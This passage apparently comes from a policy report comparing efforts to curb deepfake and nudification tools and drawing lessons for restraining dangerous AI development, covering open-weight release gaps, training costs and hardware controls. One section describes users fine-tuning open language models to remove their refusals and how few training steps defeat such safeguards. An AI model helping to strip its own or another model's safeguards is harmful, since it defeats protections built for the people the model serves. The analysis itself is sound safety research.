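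The Commission also used its existing powers over large platforms to request information from both app stores, Google Search and Meta about what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Search engines matter partly because of what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which put a named person's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app. The researchers found 22 members of the European Parliament on these sites, which they want the ban to cover.

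### The first audit

On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis and a colleague checked whether they could access the ten most-visited nudification websites from Germany and Italy. Nine were still accessible from both. The main response to the law they saw was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which falls far short of the technical safeguards the law requires.

They also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. They had good ethical reasons for not using a real photo, but this weakens the test because the ban protects identifiable people. In theory, a site could have accepted the picture only because it recognized it as AI-generated. This is hard to believe of sites that sell undressing, but a regulator would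 have to disprove it. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or letting testers legally use real pictures that people have donated for the purpose.

An audit from the first day can't show whether the ban will work. Authorities had had no time to investigate anyone, and the Commission was still taking comments on its draft guidelines, with a deadline of 8 January 2027. The one inaccessible site doesn't prove much either, since it may have closed or blocked visitors for another reason. The October traffic figures will be more useful because researchers can compare them with EU visits in the spring, provided they also count any new sites. About a sixth of the visits came from the EU, so a site that blocked EU visitors would keep most of its audience.

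At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Closing those sites would leave Qwen available to other businesses, which is The Next Web's objection to bans aimed at apps. But a replacement site would still need a host and a way to reach customers, and the existing sites relied on Cloudflare and Google to operate. Regulators may find it easier to pressure those two companies than to fine an operator whose name and country they don't know.

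## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Regulators got xAI to restrict Grok's public account within two weeks, but after Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model still drew millions of downloads a month. The table compares all seven attempts by whether activity moved elsewhere, whether total activity fell, whether newcomers found it harder to take part, and whether the tools kept improving.

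| Attempt | Who acted, and on what | How people responded | Moved? | Total fell? | Harder for newcomers? | Tools improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's ban, 2018 | Reddit and other platforms, on community spaces | Opened new forums within days | Yes | Not measured; the best-known new forum had about a tenth of the posts | Not measured; harder to find by chance | Yes |
| Face-swap tools and DeepNude, 2018–2024 | Developers and GitHub, on tools | Copied, forked and resold the code | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
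| Stable Diffusion 1, 2022–2024 | Stability AI, with a licence and output filter; later Runway, by deletion | Removed the filter and mirrored the model | Yes, to mirrors | Not measured | Not measured; probably very little | Yes, within weeks |
| Stable Diffusion 2, 2022 | Stability AI, on training data | Kept using version 1 | Most never switched | Not measured; very low on version 2 itself | Not measured; version 1 was still free | Yes, in other models |
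| Civitai's ban, 2025 | Payment companies, through Civitai, on likeness models | Archived and reposted some of them | Partly | Not measured | Not measured; probably yes | Yes |
| MrDeepFakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | A service provider and Congress, on a site and on publishing | Posted more on other sites | Probably in part | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Grok and nudification services, 2026 | Regulators and app stores, on central operators | Used Grok's private tools; sellers disguised their apps | Not measured | Steeply on Grok's X account; not measured overall | Yes on X; not measured elsewhere | Not measured |

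Nobody has a complete total for any of the seven cases. Researchers counted the posts on one forum, the downloads of one mirror or the images from one account, and people could have moved to places nobody was counting. The evidence on the tools is clearer, since they kept improving wherever anyone checked. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Internet Watch Foundation report that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it found rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large means the foundation found very few in 2024, so the figure is better evidence of a new capability than of the size of the problem.

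### What made migration quick

Bans interrupted people least when they already had copies of what was removed. DeepNude's customers had the program on their own computers, and a mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was online little more than a week after the original disappeared. The people archiving Civitai's likeness models lost access before they had finished and saved only some of them, while Grok's users had no copy of the model.

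They also needed a host. MrDeepFakes, whose owner wanted the material, was running eight days after Reddit's ban. Hugging Face had rules against the material but enforced them slowly, which helped the archivists almost as much as a willing owner would have. Kamachee and colleagues write that some of the likeness models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Tensor.Art, which also relied on card payments, was a less dependable host.

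Moving usually cost little, because other forums and the archived models were free. Google's ban on deepfake training in Colab was an exception, because forum members lost free computing power.

A few skilled people did most of the work, and everyone else only had to find out where the files had gone. A few hundred uploaders supplied nearly all of MrDeepFakes' videos, and even fewer people worked on archiving Civitai's models. A community like this should be vulnerable to losing its experts, but no one in these seven cases tried to remove them, so we don't know how quickly others would have replaced them.

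Most participants also faced little personal risk. They were anonymous, and the first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came only in April 2026. People with more to lose, such as Faceswap's leaders, were more careful.

Seven cases aren't enough to work out which of these conditions matters most, because the conditions usually occurred together. Grok's users had no copies of the model, but xAI also faced several governments at once, and either fact could explain the sharp fall in images.

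### Which supporting technologies came under pressure

Ding and colleagues sort the eleven technologies on their map by the role each plays. The table sets the seven attempts against those roles.

| Role | Technologies | Where pressure fell | What largely continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, interfaces such as apps and chatbots | Stable Diffusion 2's data, DeepNude, Grok, the EU ban | Use of models already released |
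| Distribution | Websites, social networks and messaging channels | MrDeepFakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Telegram groups, sites that ignore requests |
| Discovery | Deepfake-making communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | r/deepfakes, and app stores in 2026 | Search results, much of the advertising |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; service providers for hosting, domain names and sign-in | GitHub, Civitai, Colab, MrDeepFakes' provider | Hosting and sign-in for nudification sites |
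| Payment | Payment processors | Civitai, Tensor.Art | Cryptocurrency |

Almost every technology on the map came under some pressure between 2018 and 2026, but rarely were more than two or three under pressure at the same time. Reddit removed a community while GitHub still hosted the software. When GitHub removed DeepFaceLab six years later, MrDeepFakes was still open.

Search engines faced few consequences. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which the researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. When she searched for deepfakes of them, a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page 99.69% of the time. In letters sent in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the main search companies to block such results and payment companies to drop the sellers.

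Service providers also kept most of their customers. An Indicator audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. These companies could disrupt many sites at once, though some would find other suppliers.

American lawmakers have concentrated on individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies or developers. Among those five, Tennessee's law covers software designed to make the material, while Arkansas's covers image generators that someone has used to make it. A nudification app that nobody had used yet could break the law in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law forbidding anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify pictures with it.

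Technical standards can miss the same small developers. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, examined a report on synthetic content by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Among other measures, the report recommended blocking certain words in users' requests. That can work on a chatbot, but many nudification tools take only a photo, so there are no words to block. Labelling images as artificial also does little for the victims.

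Pressure on one company can also reach another. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualized deepfakes. Ding and colleagues want researchers to study such effects, for instance by checking whether Civitai's ban changed the number of nudification apps in app stores. Their map shows where pressure could be applied but does not yet estimate how much it would achieve.

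### Research on other banned communities

Researchers have better before-and-after counts for hate and harassment forums. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's 2015 closure of r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and of a smaller racist forum. They used nearly 670 million Reddit posts from that year. To measure hate speech, they picked out words that were unusually common in the two forums and kept those used mainly as hate speech, 18 from one forum and 23 from the other. They then matched the forums' members with similar Reddit users and compared how the two groups changed after the ban.

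More members than expected stopped using Reddit. ITPro's *Reddit's ban on hate groups leads to far less abuse* reports that use of the hate words fell by 91% among r/fatpeoplehate members, and Vice's *Study finds that banning trolls works to some degree* reports an 81% fall among members of the racist forum. Many members moved to other subreddits, where hate speech did not rise significantly. Some members started replacement forums, but Reddit quickly banned those too, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021).

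A fixed list of words would miss any new slang, so the true fall may have been smaller. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also acknowledge that the ban may have moved the behaviour to other sites.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that did move. When Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, and banned r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, their leaders directed members to independent websites. The researchers collected over six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move, and fitted this model to the daily counts:

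y_t = α₀ + β₀t + αi_t + βi_t t

Here y_t is a measure of activity on day t, such as the number of posts. The term i_t is 0 before the move and 1 after it, so α measures the sudden jump or drop and β the change in the trend. The analysis leaves out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was erratic.

Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. Daily newcomers dropped by 30% and 150%, respectively. The r/Incels figure exceeds 100% because the community had been growing, and the model measures the drop from the level its earlier trend predicted.

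The people who remained posted more per head, but the bans don't seem to have made individual members post more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched identical usernames across the old and new sites, finding 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These members had been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted 57% as much as before for r/The_Donald and 69% for r/Incels. The busiest quarter fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. Some of that fall would have happened without a ban, since people who have just had an exceptionally busy four months tend to post less in the next four.

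The smaller community was not always less toxic. When r/The_Donald's members wrote about their favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share of toxic posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. There was no significant change for r/Incels.

Reddit could enforce its bans on its own site, but an independent forum that loses a service provider can switch to another. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) studied a 2022 campaign against the largest online harassment forum. Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from attacks meant to knock it offline, dropped it on 3 September. Other protection companies, a domain provider and several major network operators also cut it off, and the forum went completely offline twice, for about a week each time.

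Vu and colleagues had a complete record of the forum's 10.1 million public posts, and collected 525,000 messages from its Telegram channels and all the posts on its main rival. Users moved to Telegram during the outages and came back when the forum did. The rival's activity didn't change significantly. By the end of 2022 the forum's posts, active users and web traffic were all down by about half. The losses were mostly among casual users, 87% of whom left. About half of the core members, the 9% who had written four-fifths of the posts, stayed. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and at first their posts were more toxic than those of existing members.

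The forum's owner kept backups, moved it to a hosting company of his own and built his own protection against attacks. The campaigners lost interest within weeks. Vu and colleagues conclude that pressuring one supplier after another is unlikely to be very effective unless someone also arrests, restrains or deters the people who maintain the site. MrDeepFakes seems to be an exception, because it closed for good after losing one supplier, without any reported arrest. Its operators may have been less determined than the forum's owner, or journalists' enquiries may have deterred them.

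Payment companies had less influence over the harassment forum than over Civitai. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal cut the forum off in 2016, and its activity did not fall. Civitai was a business with paying customers, while the forum's owner was willing to keep the site running without any. A supplier with few competitors may also hesitate to cut off a customer. In 2023 Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates, said it would revoke the forum's certificates for the dark web. It postponed the decision after someone pointed out that only one other company issued them.

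Laws can have similar results. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking, and two large sites for commercial sex advertisements closed within two weeks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarize a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith that found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, the number of sex advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen significantly. But arrests also depend on what the police choose to pursue, so they only roughly measure how much of the trade continued.

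These studies make it plausible that the bans on Reddit and MrDeepFakes reduced participation, even though some people moved. They are weaker evidence about the number of fake images. Members of a hate forum come to talk to each other, so when half of them leave, the forum has less to offer those who stay. But an image model works just as well with half as many users, and one remaining uploader can supply thousands of viewers.

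### How one site can grow while the total falls

Suppose a hub receives 1,000 posts a week and other sites receive 2,000 between them. The hub closes, and 600 of its weekly posts reappear on the other sites:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Other sites | 2,000 | 2,600 | +600 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,600 | −400 |

The total fell by 400 posts, or 13%, but a researcher who studied only the other sites would report 30% growth and might conclude that the closure had failed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro were in roughly this position when they studied the closure of MrDeepFakes.

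The other sites might also have grown without the closure. If 200 of their 600 extra posts would have appeared anyway, only 400 came from the hub. In that case, there would have been 3,200 posts a week without the closure, so the closure prevented 600.

The opposite mistake is to count only the hub and its official successor. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues would have missed anyone who left r/The_Donald for a private chat group, so they may have overstated the fall in activity. Vu and colleagues covered the forum, its Telegram channels and its main rival, so their estimate of the overall loss is more convincing. But they had no data on offline harassment and couldn't say whether the forum's victims were any safer.

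### Whether the cat is out of the bag

Kamachee and colleagues use the name "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the argument that safeguards are pointless once an unsafe version exists. On this view, if anyone can download Alibaba's video model Wan, a rival who carefully filters a new model loses customers and protects nobody. Faceswap's developers reasoned similarly when they said deepfakes would spread whether or not they took part.

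Kamachee and colleagues reply that most people don't search for the most capable tool and then work around every obstacle, and that friction may deter unskilled teenagers in particular. Their main evidence comes from online piracy. Besides the study in which legal sales rose once pirate links disappeared from search results, they cite 2017 work by Danaher and colleagues, which found that users shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. The pirated files were still available in both cases.

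The parallel with film piracy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the same film legally, but no legal product offers a fake nude of a classmate. Frustrated users might give up, settle for pictures of invented people or keep looking. The piracy studies also measured what people bought or where they went, and legal sales can rise modestly while a lot of piracy remains. Danaher also co-wrote the study of FOSTA and SESTA, in which sellers and customers found offshore sites within months. One difference may be that those sellers had an income to protect, which gave them a strong reason to help their customers find them.

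Kamachee and colleagues also argue that, besides blocking individual users, safeguards can prevent people from producing explicit images by accident, keep abusive uses from seeming normal, and make it easier for a law to target anyone who deliberately removes them. The EU's new rule on altered open models works this way.

They add that early releases shape what comes later. By the time LAION published its cleaned dataset, developers had trained many models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. This is a good argument for taking care before a release, but it also supports part of the opposing case, because cleaning the dataset did not change the models that already existed.

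The argument that a released technology can't be taken back holds best when the old version is free, good enough and easy to use. Stable Diffusion 2 had to compete with an old version like that. The argument is also strong when one skilled person can do the work for everyone else, or when a single success is enough to do the damage.

Friction matters more when harm depends on how many casual users take part, and when those users rely on a service that someone can change or close. Grok's public account is the clearest example. Friction also matters more as old files go out of date. Both arguments about Civitai's ban were partly right, because it probably restricted new models of famous people more than existing ones.

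## What the record predicts about pressure to halt dangerous AI

Friction mainly deters casual users, but the people most afraid of advanced AI worry about a few determined builders. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, argues that the world can't simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He reasons that graphics processors, the chips that run AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so organizations with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power will become able to build AGI. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

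Yudkowsky argues that voluntary restraint by the leading companies only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress stops completely everywhere. If someone persuaded Facebook's AI laboratory to stop, "some eager open-source collaborative" could do the same damage a year later. He concludes that the first group to build AGI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an unsafe one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, though he offers it only as a rough measure of the power needed and says he does not advocate it.

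Critics of plans for one AI company to disable its rivals by force can agree that AGI might kill everyone and that some project would probably build it carelessly. They argue that a company doesn't have to stop the others by itself. It could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. They also argue that a company that intended to use force would frighten its rivals into hurrying and taking more risks. Defenders of such plans mostly share the preference for regulation but doubt that anyone can persuade governments in time.

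The deepfake record is mixed evidence on whether pressure could halt dangerous AI in time. xAI restricted Grok's public account within two weeks of the first official investigation. But Congress took seven and a half years after the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit to pass a federal law against publishing them. Governments moved quickly when the harm was public and one company could stop it. With AGI, harm that obvious might come too late to serve as a warning.

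### Who has used deepfakes as a precedent

In 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew presented the speed with which Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 as a warning about "more dangerous systems in the future". They argued that the developer who first demonstrates a capability is the best target for regulation, because originating a system takes far more money and talent than copying it. Even a developer who publishes no details helps imitators, since investors will more readily fund something they know is possible. They also criticized companies that race to build powerful AI first so that they can manage it responsibly. If others copy the result within months, the race has brought the danger forward without giving the winner control. One reader replied that society should not strangle the technology "in the crib" and that the law should deal with misuse.

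Kamachee and colleagues make a narrower prediction about how people will misuse video models, based on the history of image models. They also call powerful open-weight models "likely inevitable" and want safeguards on them rather than a prohibition. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described sexual deepfakes as one of the first areas in which AI was doing widespread and devastating harm.

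None of these works examines whether pressure on decentralized groups would stop them from developing AGI. Any answer drawn from the seven cases is an inference, and its strength depends on how closely those cases resemble AGI development.

### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

The cost of training a model probably matters most. Face-swap software was cheap to train, and volunteers developed it for years despite the bans. Image generators were expensive to train, and volunteers improved base models that came from companies such as Stability AI and Alibaba. Unstable Diffusion hoped to train its own models, but its Kickstarter backers pledged only $56,177, far less than the cost of a $100 million training run. Decentralized communities were very good at copying and adapting models, but the record contains no example of one building a leading base model without a company behind it.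 Companies and governments will build AGI if it remains as expensive as today's largest models, but Yudkowsky's "open-source collaborative" is a realistic worry if AGI becomes as cheap as a face-swap program.

The largest language models are also harder to run than image models. By October 2022, hobbyists could teach Stable Diffusion a new face on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up over a terabyte even at one byte each. Most people who download it would have to rent computers to run it, and the rental company could refuse them. Smaller models will presumably reach the same ability later.

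AI developers have stronger motives than most deepfake makers. The people Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted gratification, privacy, status or an interesting technical problem, and few made much money. AI companies want revenue, and governments want an advantage over each other. The money at stake gives developers a reason to resist pressure, but relying on it also makes them easier to pressure. Civitai gave in because it needed to take card payments, while the volunteers who archived its models had no income to lose.

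AGI developers may show more restraint than deepfake makers did, because an AGI that escaped control would threaten the people who built it, whereas a fake nude hurts the person in the picture. But this danger only restrains developers who believe in it, and Yudkowsky complains that the leaders of some well-funded laboratories openly disdain the subject. Even developers who believe in the danger may be less restrained if they think progress is inevitable, as Faceswap's developers did. Someone who expects a rival to build AGI anyway may decide that it is safer to build it first.

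Legislators can define a sexual deepfake of a real person who did not consent, and many countries have banned publishing one. A dangerous model is much harder to define before it has done any damage, particularly when most people use it for ordinary work. GitHub could remove projects "designed for" non-consensual intimate imagery based on what their developers wrote, but the developer of a general model need not mention any harmful purpose. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

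AGI development would be visible at different stages from deepfake production. Deepfake makers usually publish their work, so victims and journalists can find it, but not the deepfakes they keep at home. A company can train a model for months without showing it to anyone, but a very large training run needs a data centre full of specialized chips, which is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it. Altering a finished model takes far less equipment and is about as easy to conceal as making a deepfake.

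### Altered language models

People already alter language models much as they altered Stable Diffusion. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and users fine-tune open-weight copies to refuse less. Casper found about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face. The count is a poor measure of harm, because many of them may be versions of the same few models, and people also use them for fiction or because refusals annoy them. But the models do show that one person can remove a safeguard and share the result with anyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that each developer decides alone whether to release a model, without any shared standard.

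Users who alter a model in this way are usually just removing its refusal to share knowledge it already had. Casper says the best methods for making such refusals permanent withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start. For safety, they used fairly harmless biology that overlaps with knowledge about biological weapons as a stand-in. Their filter first flagged any training document containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, they removed all of these, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to teach them the missing material.

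The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. They did no worse on unrelated tests. Filters on image models have failed much sooner, and Creţu and colleagues undid one in 16 minutes.

The difference may lie in the material needed for retraining. Anyone can find 200 pictures of a subject online, but specialist knowledge is scarce. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents they used for retraining and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

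A filtered model could still use facts filtered out of its training data when someone supplied them with the question, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood this method combined with fine-tuning. For an attacker who already has the equipment and the data, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many. The models were also small, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

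Filtering could prevent many people without expertise from using a downloaded model to build a biological weapon. It offers much less protection against AGI, where the worrying abilities are research, programming and planning. Developers train these into their models on purpose because customers pay for them.

### Why the standard of success differs

If four-fifths of the people who make NCII stopped, and the others made no more than before, the number of victims would probably fall a great deal. Most people would call that a success. A disaster that has to happen only once requires a different calculation. As with repeated attempts to generate an image, if each of n groups has a probability p of causing it, the chance that at least one does is

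1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what happens when a ban reduces the number of groups from 100 to 20.

| Chance for each group | At least one disaster, 100 groups | At least one disaster, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 63% | 18% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 88% |

At 1% per group, the ban removes most of the risk but leaves almost a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. At 10%, it makes little difference. These probabilities are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, and the formula assumes that every group is equally dangerous and that their failures are independent. Groups that adapt the same base model would share its faults and tend to fail together, so for a given p, the chance of at least one disaster would be lower than the table shows.

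The formula also has to cover a fixed period. If each group carries a 1% risk per year, the combined risk from 20 groups reaches 63% after five years. In that case the ban has delayed the outcome, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

Pressure may also remove the wrong groups. In the harassment forum that Vu and colleagues studied, core members were much more likely to stay than casual users. Suppose that 80 of the 100 AI groups are careful, with a 0.1% risk each, and 20 are reckless, with a 4.6% risk each. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. If the careful 80 obey a ban and the reckless 20 ignore it, the chance falls only to 61%. The opposite could also happen, because the groups with the most powerful models are large companies with known addresses, which a government can reach more easily than anonymous forum members.

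### How fast the cost barrier could fall

The number of possible builders depends partly on how quickly training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If a training run costs $100 million today, the same ability would cost

$100 million ÷ 6² ≈ $2.8 million

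after two years. The result is very sensitive to the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked for individual models that had matched an older one with less computing. Those cases gave anything from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and they consider that method quite unreliable.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after two years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
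|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $25 million | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | $1 million | 2 years |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that outsiders learn the new methods, though companies can keep them secret. It covers only the computing for one successful run, so a newcomer would need considerably more money for salaries, data and failed experiments. But it also leaves out cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which would reduce the $2.8 million to about $1.6 million. The paper also warns that AI could speed up research on algorithms by automating it.

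The leading developers would also keep improving their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The newcomer with $2.8 million would therefore have a model two years out of date. If defenders can use better models to prepare, an old model may no longer be very dangerous. But if some level of ability is dangerous no matter what models others have, as Yudkowsky believes, the delay gives no lasting protection.

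### The gap between open and closed models

Most groups wouldn't have to wait for training to become cheap, because a company may publish a comparable model first. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When the lag is counted only to the day their weights were released, several leading open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind. Laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the frontier could be longer.

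Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on scores from research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a closed model, in June, and Kimi's weights came out five months later, in November.

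For now, when many groups obtain a new ability depends more on what a few companies decide to publish than on falling costs. Even if training costs fell sixfold each year, a $100 million run would take 2.6 years to fall to $1 million, while leading open models have typically matched closed ones within about two to seven months. A released model can also turn out to be more capable than its developer knew. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, DreamBooth made it far better at depicting private individuals. In February 2025, researchers showed that about a thousand worked examples could teach an existing language model to reason at length, which let people do more with models from the year before.

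### What an open release adds

It helps to know how much harm a release adds before asking companies to stop publishing weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk, meaning the increase in misuse compared with what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specifying the threat, assessing the existing risk, assessing the existing defences, giving evidence of the risk the open model adds, judging how hard that added risk is to defend against, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties.

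Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and NCII, and found that most of the studies had not clearly shown a marginal risk. They also describe what the public would lose without open models. Outside researchers can examine open weights and repeat experiments on them, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company. Open models also give customers more suppliers and keep a few firms from deciding for everyone what a model may say. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a release is irreversible, but they want evidence of added harm before governments restrict one.

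More evidence has appeared since early 2024. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested an open model on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. This establishes a threat, but the marginal risk also depends on what the same work would have cost using a skilled person or a closed model, and on how quickly Firefox can deliver its updates. The developer of a closed model could at least watch for such requests and block the account. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the subject after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He noted that emergency responders were under strain, but thought this looked like "the system working", since people were finding and repairing the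 faults.

How much one company's restraint matters also depends on marginal risk. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, it scored lower than Kimi on the index that Raschka used (323 against 337), so it probably added little to what a malicious user could already do, and withholding it would have protected few people. Moonshot's choice mattered more because no open model scored higher than Kimi. A policy of restraint therefore has to include whichever company is about to publish the strongest open model, and in late 2026 that company is likely to be Chinese.

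### Pressure before release

If all the companies able to train a leading model withheld its weights, decentralized groups would probably not build an equivalent for some years. They would keep improving the best model they already had, as users did when they rejected Stable Diffusion 2 and stayed with version 1. This prediction is fairly reliable while training remains expensive, but less so as costs fall. It also depends on the weights staying private. Someone leaked the first Stable Diffusion weights days before the official release, and Runway published version 1.5 while its partner was still holding it back.

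If only some of the companies refrained, the delay would likely last until another company published something similar, or roughly two to seven months based on recent gaps. That could be long enough to fix known security flaws but not to solve the problem of controlling AGI. The companies that refrained would also lose users to those that did not, so voluntary agreements would probably weaken unless laws supported them.

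Withholding weights does not reduce the danger from the companies' own closed models. To reduce that danger, governments would have to stop or limit training. None of the seven cases tested such a measure.

### Pressure after release

Once a dangerous model is public, bans and removals will probably not end access to it. Mirrors will likely appear within days or weeks, followed by versions that refuse fewer requests, and volunteers will keep improving the software around them. Removal from the main hosts would still make the model harder for casual users to find. Prosecutions might deter people with a reputation and a career to protect.

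These measures are worth taking against fraud or harassment, where each user who gives up means less harm. They would do little against a disaster that one determined group could cause. Very large models may be a partial exception as long as people have to rent the machines that run them, because cloud companies could refuse to host a particular model. A service that keeps its model on its own servers is even easier to restrict, and the Grok case suggests that its owner could change it within days under enough pressure.

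### Pressure on computing hardware

The deepfake record contains little evidence about restricting hardware. The closest case is Google's 2022 ban on deepfake training in Colab, and nobody restricted the graphics cards that people had at home. Predictions about hardware restrictions therefore rest mainly on how chips differ from software.

Volunteers can't copy a chip and post it on another site, and the most advanced chips are concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If those two governments agreed to monitor large data centres, they could oversee roughly four-fifths of that computing power. Such an agreement would probably prevent small groups from training a leading model in secret, and it would limit the large companies too.

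The limit would have to become stricter every year as training became more efficient. Suppose the governments required permission for any training run above a certain amount of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, the governments would have to lower the threshold ninefold after two years to cover the same ability. At a sixfold gain, they would have to lower it 36-fold. The rule would gradually extend from a few giant data centres to universities and ordinary businesses, which would object. Inspectors would also have many more chips to track, because the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

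Hardware controls could therefore delay a dangerous capability by years if the main chip-owning countries took part and nobody had yet published a model with that capability. After publication, the controls would have to cover the chips needed to run or fine-tune the model. Those tasks take far fewer chips than training does, and many of the chips would already be in private hands.
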